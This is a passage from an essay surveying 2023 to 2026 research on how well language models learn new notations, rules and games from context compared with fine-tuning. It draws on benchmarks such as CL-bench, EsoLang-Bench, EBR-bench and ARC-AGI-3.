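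To check whether the models had simply failed to learn the rule, Lepori and colleagues listed each word with its coordinates instead of giving a walk. Some models then scored above 75%. So the models could often apply the rule when the grid was written out, but not when they had to rely on the map they had built from the walk. Their representations of the words also reflected the grid less well in the worked examples than in the walk.

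Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did better but did not solve the task. The tests covered GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Some handled the lines fairly well, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. With the coordinates written out, both Gemini models were almost perfect. They could usually identify a walk as coming from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, although the grading was lenient and did not check where they placed the words. Telling the models about the grid in advance improved their answers, but they still made mistakes.

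These models are all old now, and the failure may not be permanent even for models of this kind. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models solved examples from other hidden structures, each with its own observations and instructions. The models then made better use of the structure in front of them, and they also improved on Othello, web tasks and the ARC-AGI puzzles. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with several rounds on the same grid, without success. Solved examples from other structures may teach a model something that more practice on the same structure does not.

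Conversely, a model can apply a concept but be unable to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a hidden rule, such as one that requires at least two of three features to have certain values. The examples ruled out every other rule of the same kind. The models often labelled new cases correctly but rarely stated the whole rule, and the rules they stated tended to include irrelevant features. So a model's notes may be a poor record of what it has picked up from its context.

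### Renamed actions in a long chain of thought

The grid experiments mostly tested what models do with text somebody else wrote. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied what changes while a model works on a problem for thousands of tokens. They used Blocksworld, a puzzle about picking up and stacking blocks, but renamed every action, so "pick up" might become "attack". They made 15 sets of names and recorded the activations of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, as it worked.

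At first the model's representation of an action depended heavily on the action's name. Over about 7,000 tokens, representations of the same action under different names grew much more alike, while those of different actions moved apart. The change levelled off around when the model stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. An earlier version of the model, without training in long reasoning, changed in nearly the same way when it read the same chains of thought. The ability therefore predates reasoning training, which mainly taught the model to write the long text that the ability requires.

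To test whether the new representations were useful, the researchers took them from solved puzzles and mixed them into the early part of the model's work on other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points with some sets of names, but by less on average. Representations averaged over all the names helped more than those from the same set of names, so the useful part was apparently the information about what the action did. Even random numbers helped when added in the first ten layers, perhaps because they weakened the names' misleading old meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the refined representations clearly worked better than random numbers.

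This counts against Byrnes's claim that each forward pass looks at the context afresh. With the same weights, the model represents "attack" differently after 7,000 tokens of work than it did at the start. The result counts less against his main claim, because "attack" was just a strange name for a familiar idea, picking up a block. Someone who doesn't know what an eigenvector is can't learn it by matching the word to a concept they already have. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of puzzle.

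New meanings also seem to form in a model's later layers. Llama 2 recognises most familiar words by about layer 7. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of a ring, but Llama 3.1 still represented them as similar at layer 6 and moved them to opposite sides only around layer 26. The model has 32 layers, so few remain in which to use the new meaning. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making such meanings available to earlier layers might help. Without such a change, a model has to write a meaning out as text to get it back to its early layers.

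## Tests of learning new notations and rules from context

The most direct test of what a model can learn from context is to give it unfamiliar material and set it problems. Such material is hard to find because current models were trained on a large share of what people have published. To obtain it, researchers have trained a model only on old text, paid experts to invent new subjects, picked languages that hardly anyone uses, and given familiar things new names.

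### Python for a model from 1930

The closest test to the linear algebra experiment that Byrnes proposed used talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The text predates both digital computers and Python. They put a few Python functions in the model's context and asked it to write new ones.

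The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short exercises that each give the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model had 100 attempts at each problem and solved it if at least one was correct. This rule is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

Levine and colleagues ran the same test on modern twins, which have the same architecture but were trained on web pages, including pages with code. The twins did far better, but seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The models trained on old text improved slowly but steadily with more training. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples.

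In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f" and "z" becomes "e". If x is a letter's position, counting from 0, the function computes (x + 5) mod 26. Talkie had to write the decoding function, and it wrote (x − 5) mod 26. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but the answer differs from the encoding function by one character, and a model that mostly copies and sometimes varies a symbol could also produce the minus sign in 100 attempts. Knowing how often talkie got this right, and what else it tried, would help show which explanation is right.

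Some later text got into the training data because libraries misdate documents and modern editors add introductions to old ones. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned a little about the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with their own model, described in *A Language Model from 1913*, and still found leaks hard to eliminate. But any leaked text about computers would have made Python easier for talkie, so leaks can't explain its poor results.

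A more likely explanation is that talkie is a weak model. Its training text came from scanned pages, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In trials by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. On standard tests run by Luo and colleagues, talkie scored only a little above GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. On easy science questions, talkie got 55.8%, GPT-2 XL 50.8% and a small model from 2025 77.4%. In-context learning became well known only with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, so talkie may be too weak to learn much from context on any subject.

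In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer known as ricdomolm instead tried to put programming into talkie's weights by fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of software repair. The fine-tuned model fixed about 20 of 446 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The modern twin, after the same fine-tuning, fixed about 26, so having read the web beforehand gave it only a small advantage. Fixing real bugs is much harder than writing the one-line programs that talkie produced from examples in its context. But 100,000 records are also far more material than a few functions, so the difference may be due as much to the amount of teaching as to where the model stored it.

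A stronger model would be a better test. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. *Chronologic* (2026), a September study of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight talkie. On the study's knowledge questions, talkie scored 22.6% and Kimi K3, a modern model, scored 94.4%.

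Talkie could apply a new notation, but only in the simplest cases. It had only a handful of examples and no explanation of the language, so nobody has yet shown whether a model of this kind could work through a programming textbook.

### Invented laws and manuals

To test much stronger models, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write material that no model could have seen. Their test, CL-bench, has 500 contexts. Some are entirely invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents. Others change something real, like a mathematical definition, or cover a subject so narrow or recent that little about it would have reached the training data. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work on average, and the average input was about 10,000 tokens, so space in the context window was not a problem.

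The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of them, which confirms that the answers were not already in the weights. With the context, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Dou and colleagues published these results in February 2026 using models from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

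The scores also look worse than they would under a gentler rule. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, and each result were independent of the others, it would solve

0.92^16.6 ≈ 25%

of the tasks. At 98% per criterion it would solve 72%. A fairly small improvement in reliability could therefore triple the score.

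However, the criteria are not independent. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists a system built on GPT-5-mini that met 63.4% of the criteria and solved 26% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, it would have solved about one task in 2,000. The system must have got some tasks entirely right and others badly wrong. A score of 24% probably reflects a similar mixture rather than a model that nearly always falls just short.

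On the same page, six systems that all used GPT-5-mini as their model scored between 12% and 26%, depending on the software that managed the context.

Some of the criteria have little to do with learning. Formatting mistakes played a part in 35% of GPT-5.1's failures. But Dou and colleagues also found that it had ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misused something in 62%. (Many answers had more than one fault.)

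In one of their examples of a model ignoring its context, Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for a drone delivery system. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and insisted on a command that skips the safety checks. The model correctly refused, since the manual contains no such command. It then wrote a safer plan, but left out the compulsory step of requesting airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It could check a command the user named against the manual, but it missed a rule the user hadn't mentioned.

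CL-bench requires a model both to apply a concept on request and to use it unprompted, because an expert can write a task that depends on a rule without naming the rule. Wu and Xiao's short questions mostly required applying a concept on request, and GPT-6 Astra answered them almost perfectly when it had the definition.

### Stated rules and hidden laws

CL-bench also tests whether models can find a law that the context does not state. Tasks in one category provide experimental data, observation records or a simulated environment, and models solved 11.8% of them on average. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding laws in data is harder for models than applying laws they are given.

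Results vary within the category. On the tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1%, which is higher than its score on the whole test, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. Scores on observational data and simulations lowered the category average. The best models were therefore no worse at working from experimental results than at following a stated rule. But where the underlying science is familiar, these tasks are weak evidence about learning new concepts. One of them is about electrons spiralling in a magnetic field, and models know that physics from training.

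Finding a law is closer to extending a concept than applying a rule is. But the experts had already chosen the data and the question, which is a large part of making a discovery. People had done the same for BACON.1 when it rediscovered Kepler's third law.

The results for stated rules bear more directly on Byrnes's argument. When the context contained regulations, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. When it contained a new mathematical system, most models solved fewer than 15%. A reader can often look up one regulation without understanding the rest, but mathematical definitions build on one another, which is why Byrnes expects a model given a linear algebra textbook to fail. If the systems were new enough, his argument implies that the models of 2025 should have failed completely. They had particular trouble with these systems but still solved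 some of the tasks.

More reasoning effort helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of all the tasks at a low setting and 23.7% at a high one. GPT-5.2, a newer model, gained even less from the extra effort on several kinds of task and did worse overall, at 18.1%. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often lost track of a chain of causes in a long context and broke rules that the context stated explicitly.

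### Programming in languages hardly anyone uses

Programmers sometimes design languages as jokes or puzzles. In Shakespeare, a program is the script of a play. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks mean anything. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of numbered cells and change the numbers in them. To add the number in one cell to the number in the next, a programmer writes:

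`[->+<]`

The brackets repeat the commands inside them until the current cell reaches zero. On each pass, the loop subtracts one, moves right, adds one and moves back left. A programmer can learn all eight commands in a few minutes, but sorting a list with them takes a very long program that is easy to get wrong.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 ordinary programming problems to solve in five esoteric languages, with the language's full documentation in the context. The best models solved every problem in Python. GPT-5.4 solved two of the 80 in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When models could see their program's output and revise the program up to five times, the best score in any of the five languages was 11.2%.

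Examples help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier test in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language related to Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

On its own, this would be good evidence for Byrnes, because the models had the rules in context and knew how to solve the problems but still could not write the programs. But the same researchers got a very different result in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), when they tested coding agents, which can save files and run programs as they work. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, could test its programs without limit, and had three submissions per problem. It never saw the tests that decided whether it passed.

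GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and every problem in Befunge-98, Whitespace and Shakespeare. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the Brainfuck problems. Neither model's weights had changed.

The agents reached these scores largely by avoiding writing Brainfuck by hand. Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. Without being prompted to, Opus then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. In Python, the model could name each memory cell, write the procedure for adding two numbers once, and reuse it in later problems.

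When Sharma and colleagues required the agents to write Brainfuck directly instead of generating it from Python, Opus solved 27 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 29. GPT-5.4 had solved only two without an agent's tools, and being able to test and revise freely was probably a large part of the improvement. Generating the code from JavaScript instead of Python made little difference, so the benefit of generating it came from working in a familiar language.

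### Advice compared with working code

Weaker agents did not find the method on their own, so Sharma and colleagues tried to teach it to them. Some got written advice, based on Opus's work, to generate the code, build reusable parts, test them, and fix the generator instead of the Brainfuck. Others got both this advice and a library of working Python parts for jobs such as choosing cells and printing numbers. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

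| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved alone (of 80) | With written advice | With the code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice was correct but barely helped, while the library raised Sonnet to Opus's level. This resembles Anderson's distinction between a remembered instruction and a compiled rule, since the library does part of the work that the advice only describes. Another model had done the compiling and produced a file that Sonnet could use immediately, with its weights unchanged. Haiku had the same file but could not put the parts together, so a model still needed some ability to use the library.

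Allowing more test runs also helped only the agents that could learn from the results. Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the number of runs allowed per problem rose from three to unlimited, while Haiku stayed near zero.

The six agents in the study scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of fixing bugs in Python projects. Their averages across the four strange languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Models that score similarly on familiar work can therefore differ widely in how well they handle an unfamiliar notation, so one model's failure is weak evidence that the others would fail.

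None of these languages was entirely new to the models. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public projects labelled Brainfuck on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 125 for Whitespace and 11 for Shakespeare, compared with 684,596 for Python. A model's training data will have included descriptions of Brainfuck and some programs written in it. The tests therefore show what models can do with a notation that was rare in their training data, rather than one missing from their weights.

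The agents learned to apply the rules of these languages to new problems, but their lower scores without Python show that they did not become fluent in Brainfuck. Nobody told them to use Python to generate the code, but they knew from training the old idea of writing one program that produces another. Translating a new notation into a familiar one worked very well here because Python can do anything a Brainfuck program does. A student of linear algebra can use the same approach, up to a point, by writing out every matrix product as ordinary arithmetic. It would be less help with a concept that has no familiar equivalent.

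### Puzzles with renamed actions

Planning puzzles test the opposite case, in which the idea is familiar and only the words are strange. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Kharlapenko and colleagues used, but renames the actions and facts. A model can "attack" (pick up) a block only if "province" (nothing is on top of the block), "planet" (the block is on the table) and "harmony" (the hand is empty) all hold. The prompt states every rule in full, so the two versions would be equally easy for a program that ignores the meanings of words.

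Language models solved far fewer block puzzles when the names in them were changed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best model without training in long reasoning solved 62.6% of the ordinary puzzles, but no such model reached 5% on the renamed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings of letters.

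The ordinary models had apparently relied on what they knew about blocks. o1-preview could follow rules stated in words whose usual meanings didn't help, by writing out a chain of thought, but its accuracy still fell by nearly half. This fits the gradual change that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in a reasoning model's representations.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, later tested GPT-5 and two other reasoning models on a wider range of planning problems. When the problems used ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. All three models did worse when the names were meaningless, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

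To solve such a puzzle, a model must apply the stated rules many times in the right order, choosing one at each step. The puzzle is a good test of whether a model follows the context when its weights favor a different answer, but not of whether it can learn an unfamiliar structure.

### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the web. A linguist has written a grammar of it, which makes it possible to test whether a model can learn a language from a book. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models material from the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a correct one:

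| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

At the time, most models' context windows were too short for the whole book. In 2024 Google put all of it into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model, with its weights unchanged, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person who had learned from the same book.

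The book's grammar explanations may have contributed very little. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the book's example sentences and their translations from the explanations, and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. The models seem to have learned much as people do in Logan's theory, by collecting solved cases and finding the closest one.

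This makes the success less relevant to a textbook in a new science, where a reader has to understand the explanations. Translation does come closer than most tests to unprompted use, because the translator has to notice which words and endings a sentence needs without being told. But every language has ways to name things and say who did what to whom, so a model that reads about Kalamang already has most of the concepts it needs.

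### Textbook passages and proof exercises

Mathematics textbooks can help a model a little even without any change of weights. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, gave a small open model 300 exercises from university textbooks, most of which required a long proof. Without any help, it solved 13.25%. They then put passages from the same textbook into its context, always using the same number of tokens:

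| What the context contained | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the book | 13.25% |
| Random passages | 14.00% |
| Passages from the same chapter and those just before it | 14.71% |
| Relevant theorems with their proofs | 15.54% |
| The same, with missing steps in the proofs written out | 17.38% |

Textbook authors often skip steps that they expect readers to supply. Writing these steps out helped about as much as adding the relevant theorems and proofs had. This gives some support to the suggestion, from the commenter who argued with Byrnes, that a model could write better explanations for itself than the book's. However, stronger models wrote the missing steps here.

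The passages covered familiar subjects, such as topology and probability, so most of their content was probably already in the model's training data. Proving something new from them goes a little beyond applying a rule, because the model has to find the proof itself, but it is given the statement to prove.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. After training on about 365,000 questions and proofs, the same model solved 43.86% of the exercises with no passages in its context. Fang and colleagues had removed every book used in the test from this training material, so the model had not learned the contents of those books, and much of its gain probably came from practice in writing proofs.

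## Whether practice helps a model whose weights stay fixed

A model can practise without fine-tuning by attempting a task many times and reading what it wrote about earlier attempts. A person who practises this way also gets quicker and makes fewer mistakes, often without being able to say what has changed. But a model with fixed weights keeps only the text it carries forward, and Byrnes doubts that such text helps much. In early 2026 the evidence mostly supported him, but by autumn newer models had begun to improve with practice.

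### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench around it because the game is too obscure for models to have memorised, needs very little spatial reasoning and takes a long time to master. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version, in which a model plays the first five days of the game's campaign ten times. The first eight games are practice, and the better of the last two is its score. The maximum score is 21 objectives, and the model has to find out for itself what they are. An experienced player takes two to four hours per game.

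The model can look up the rules and the cards at any time, but it retains much less of earlier games. Most models compact their context at 250,000 tokens, several times in a single game, so by the tenth game a model has only summaries and its own notes from the first game.

A high score may simply mean that a model is good at games. To measure learning, Epoch AI runs the same model again with only two games and tells it to score as high as it can from the start:

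learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games without practice

If a model reaches 12 objectives after eight practice games and 9 without them, its learning score is 3. Each number is the better result from two games, so a lucky game is equally likely to raise either number.

### From no learning to five objectives

When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, it had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play 30 games in a row. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but they were already better in their first games. The first learning scores, from later that month, were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

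By October, several leading models had learning scores of two to three objectives, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one experimental setting. That was the best result across several models and settings, so luck probably contributed to it. Still, the rise from zero to two or three objectives in about three months is hard to dismiss. Epoch AI says that more capable models also took better notes.

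The earlier models had practised badly. Before each game, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Decks can be roughly sorted into 32 types, but every model used one type for at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as some older models.

A strategy guide from an experienced player raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and gave step-by-step instructions, helped more. So these models benefited somewhat from another player's notes, even though they didn't benefit from their own.

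Epoch AI also ran models for 18 games, but dropped these runs on 22 September because the extra games had little effect and cost a lot. People's gains also shrink with practice, roughly following a power law, but someone who has played a game this complex ten times usually has plenty left to learn. The result covers only models tested between late July and late September, so it may not hold for newer models that take better notes.

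Longer tasks of other kinds show a similar trend. Agents in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) work on each task for at least 12 hours and get feedback as they go. ByteDance Seed found that the agents' average performance closely followed an S-shaped curve over time, and that the learning speed of new models doubled about every three months. But an average over many tasks can be smooth even if progress on each one comes in jumps, as with people's learning curves.

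### How people did on the same game

Epoch AI recruited 15 people, some of whom knew the game, and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus for high scores. They could play up to ten games through a text interface built on the same game engine. Two dropped out early. The best participant reached all 21 objectives.

People's learning scores are not directly comparable with the models'. Epoch AI could not erase a person's memory and have them start again, so it compared each person's last two games with their first two. People knew that the first games did not count, so they could have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. But the records of their games suggest that they did try.

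GPT-6 Astra was the first model to score above the median person on average, partly because it found a card that let it avoid much of the game's planning, including how to travel efficiently. With this card it got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the researchers behind the test. The best human participant had used the same trick. Earlier models had also played the card but never worked out how much it could do.

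Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to test learning in general rather than the discovery of a single trick. Several other leading models scored about as well without the card, so the ban probably does not distort comparisons with older results. A trick like this is the easiest kind of lesson to keep in notes, because it takes only a sentence or two to write down, and a model that reads the note can use the card in its next game.

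### What an outside audit found

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits AI tests, to review EBR-bench in July. The auditors praised the game as a test but thought the setup might hide some of the models' ability to learn. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them.

The auditors suggested switching off notes and compaction to see what each contributed. Epoch AI considered this impractical because a model cannot finish even one game without compaction. It regards the two-game runs as a partial substitute. It did follow the auditors' suggestion to run more games, and found the null result with 18 games. It declined to make models reorganise their notes regularly or to warn them before compaction, because it wants to test how they perform without that help. It also let each company's models keep their own method of compaction.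 Epoch AI accepts that the test probably does not measure the most that models could learn.

Compaction can affect scores as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting at 250,000 tokens with compacting near the full context window. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Keeping more of the original text therefore helped Claude Fable 5 and apparently hurt GPT-5.5.

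### Full context compared with notes

Because EBR-bench always involves compaction, it cannot show how a model would learn if it kept everything. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Dou and colleagues' CL-bench, makes that comparison. It has six series of related problems, each with a hidden structure that a model can discover only by working through the problems. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

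Each system works through a series once with its history and once with a reset after every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history provides:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is the test's leaderboard, and by late November some of its figures differed from those in the paper:

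| Model | Memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (an agent with compaction) | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (retrieves the ten most relevant memories) | 20.2% | 22.4% |
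| GPT-5.4 | Codex (an agent with compaction) | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (keeps a playbook of lessons) | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That conclusion is a bit too strong, because Mem0 did at least as well as plain context with GPT-5.4 and the margins of error are wide. But notepads did worse than the full history with both models, and ACE did much worse even though it cost over three times as much to run.

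Keeping notes can make a model perform worse than having no memory. In a poker task of 120 hands against an opponent with exploitable habits, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 points when it had no memory of earlier hands, 340 with its full history and 115 with a notepad. The figure without history comes from a single run, so the true difference may be smaller. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa suggested that a model may become confident in what it has written down and find it harder to revise. EBR-bench's auditors had noticed the same weakness.

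Another failure looks more like the one Byrnes would predict, in which a model doesn't use a concept unless prompted. One agent had to estimate survival in 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies, each of which measured only some of the relevant variables. By the 15th study, its notes contained useful information from earlier ones, but it decided that 28 of the groups did not apply to that study and gave the same estimates for all 28.

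All the models on the leaderboard date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they predate the models that learned from practice in EBR-bench. The researchers also didn't test any system that updates its weights. Asawa expects such systems to outperform context-based methods in the long run, though he thinks context-based methods still have a year or two of easy improvements ahead.

OpenAI has already made some of these improvements in Codex, where Astra can now keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

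### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals are not given, so a player has to work them out by trying things. Leading models scored at most 0.37% when it came out in March 2026, according to *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* by Lao Guo's Learning Space. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's September scores under two arrangements. In the first, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. In the second, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier steps, with compaction for long games.

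| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weights are the same in both columns. When its earlier reasoning is available, Astra needs little new reasoning for each move, presumably because it does not have to work out the game again from its notes. On games it solved both with and without its earlier reasoning, keeping that reasoning also cut token use by 49%.

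Astra's notes were unusually compact. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to plan several moves ahead. For example, "retract10 to2" described a change to one of a game's mechanisms. This is a modest example of a model inventing a notation and using it without changing its weights. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals and need only very basic knowledge, so the concepts behind the notation were probably familiar.

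ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions to measure how efficiently a player learns. At maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison covers how quickly a player solves an unfamiliar game, so it doesn't show that Astra improves by playing the same game repeatedly.

### A better plan or fewer mistakes

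Practice can give a player a better plan, or it can help them carry out the same plan faster and with fewer mistakes. Steve Faloon's memory for digits kept improving for about 50 hours after his written method had stopped changing. A model with fixed weights cannot improve like that. Two copies that start from the same text will play equally well on average, even if one wrote the text after eight games and the other has never played. Practice can still reduce a model's mistakes, but only by adding something to the context, such as solved cases or warnings.

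The closest thing to a measure of careless play is fatigue in Earthborne Rangers. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula, in which the player also draws one card each round:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
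| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Although the models had the rules, they played only about half as many rounds as the expert. They pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles in their way, and they still did this after 30 games of practice. However, fatigue also depends on the plan, since a better deck or the banned card reduces it. These figures come from models that did not learn, so we cannot tell from them whether the later gains of two to five objectives came from better plans or fewer mistakes.

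Two tasks in Continual Learning Bench reward speed directly. In the database task, a model scores higher if it answers after fewer exploratory queries. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code scored 0.55 per question with its history and 0.21 without it. But a newcomer with good notes would save queries too, because most of the benefit comes from knowing where things are in the database.

ARC Prize noticed that once leading models understand how one of its games works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. In such simple games, a correct description of the rules may be enough for a model to play well. It was not enough in Earthborne Rangers, where the models had a full description from the start and still played badly.

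A model can also put what it learns into a program, which carries out the plan the same way every time. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, added others for fighting and for guards on patrol, and checked their predictions against what happened. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models have an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The models that played more practice games against the strongest opponents tended to score higher, though better models may simply reach the practice stage sooner. Like the Python library that helped weaker agents with Brainfuck, such a program serves the same purpose as a compiled rule, but only where the model can spell out the whole procedure.

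None of these tests separates fluency from a better plan. Researchers could try to separate them by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra, without a chain of thought, can do about half of the tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Researchers could show a model positions from a new game before and after it had practised, and have it choose a move immediately. If it chose better with its notes in context, the notes would have replaced some of the reasoning it once had to write out.

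## The same knowledge in context and in weights compared

A model that fails with a text in its context might fail just as badly after training on that text. To find out, researchers ask a model the same questions with the material in its context and after training on it. Context works much better in some of these comparisons and worse in others, depending on what the model has to do with the material and how long it trains.

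### Facts that work in only one direction

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "B's mother is A" often cannot correctly answer who A's son is, a failure known as the reversal curse. The same model can answer easily when the sentence is in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, studied this difference using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and sets of made-up facts. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put them in its context, then compared the probabilities it assigned to several possible answers.

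The gap was widest for fictional celebrities. For one group, the training sentences always gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model got nearly every question right with all the sentences in context, but nearly every question wrong after fine-tuning. Picking one of the four names at random would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names of other celebrities that it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence.

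The model also did much better on syllogisms with the premises in context than after fine-tuning. For example, it had to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The fine-tuned model did better than chance here, perhaps because some syllogisms only require associating words that appeared together.

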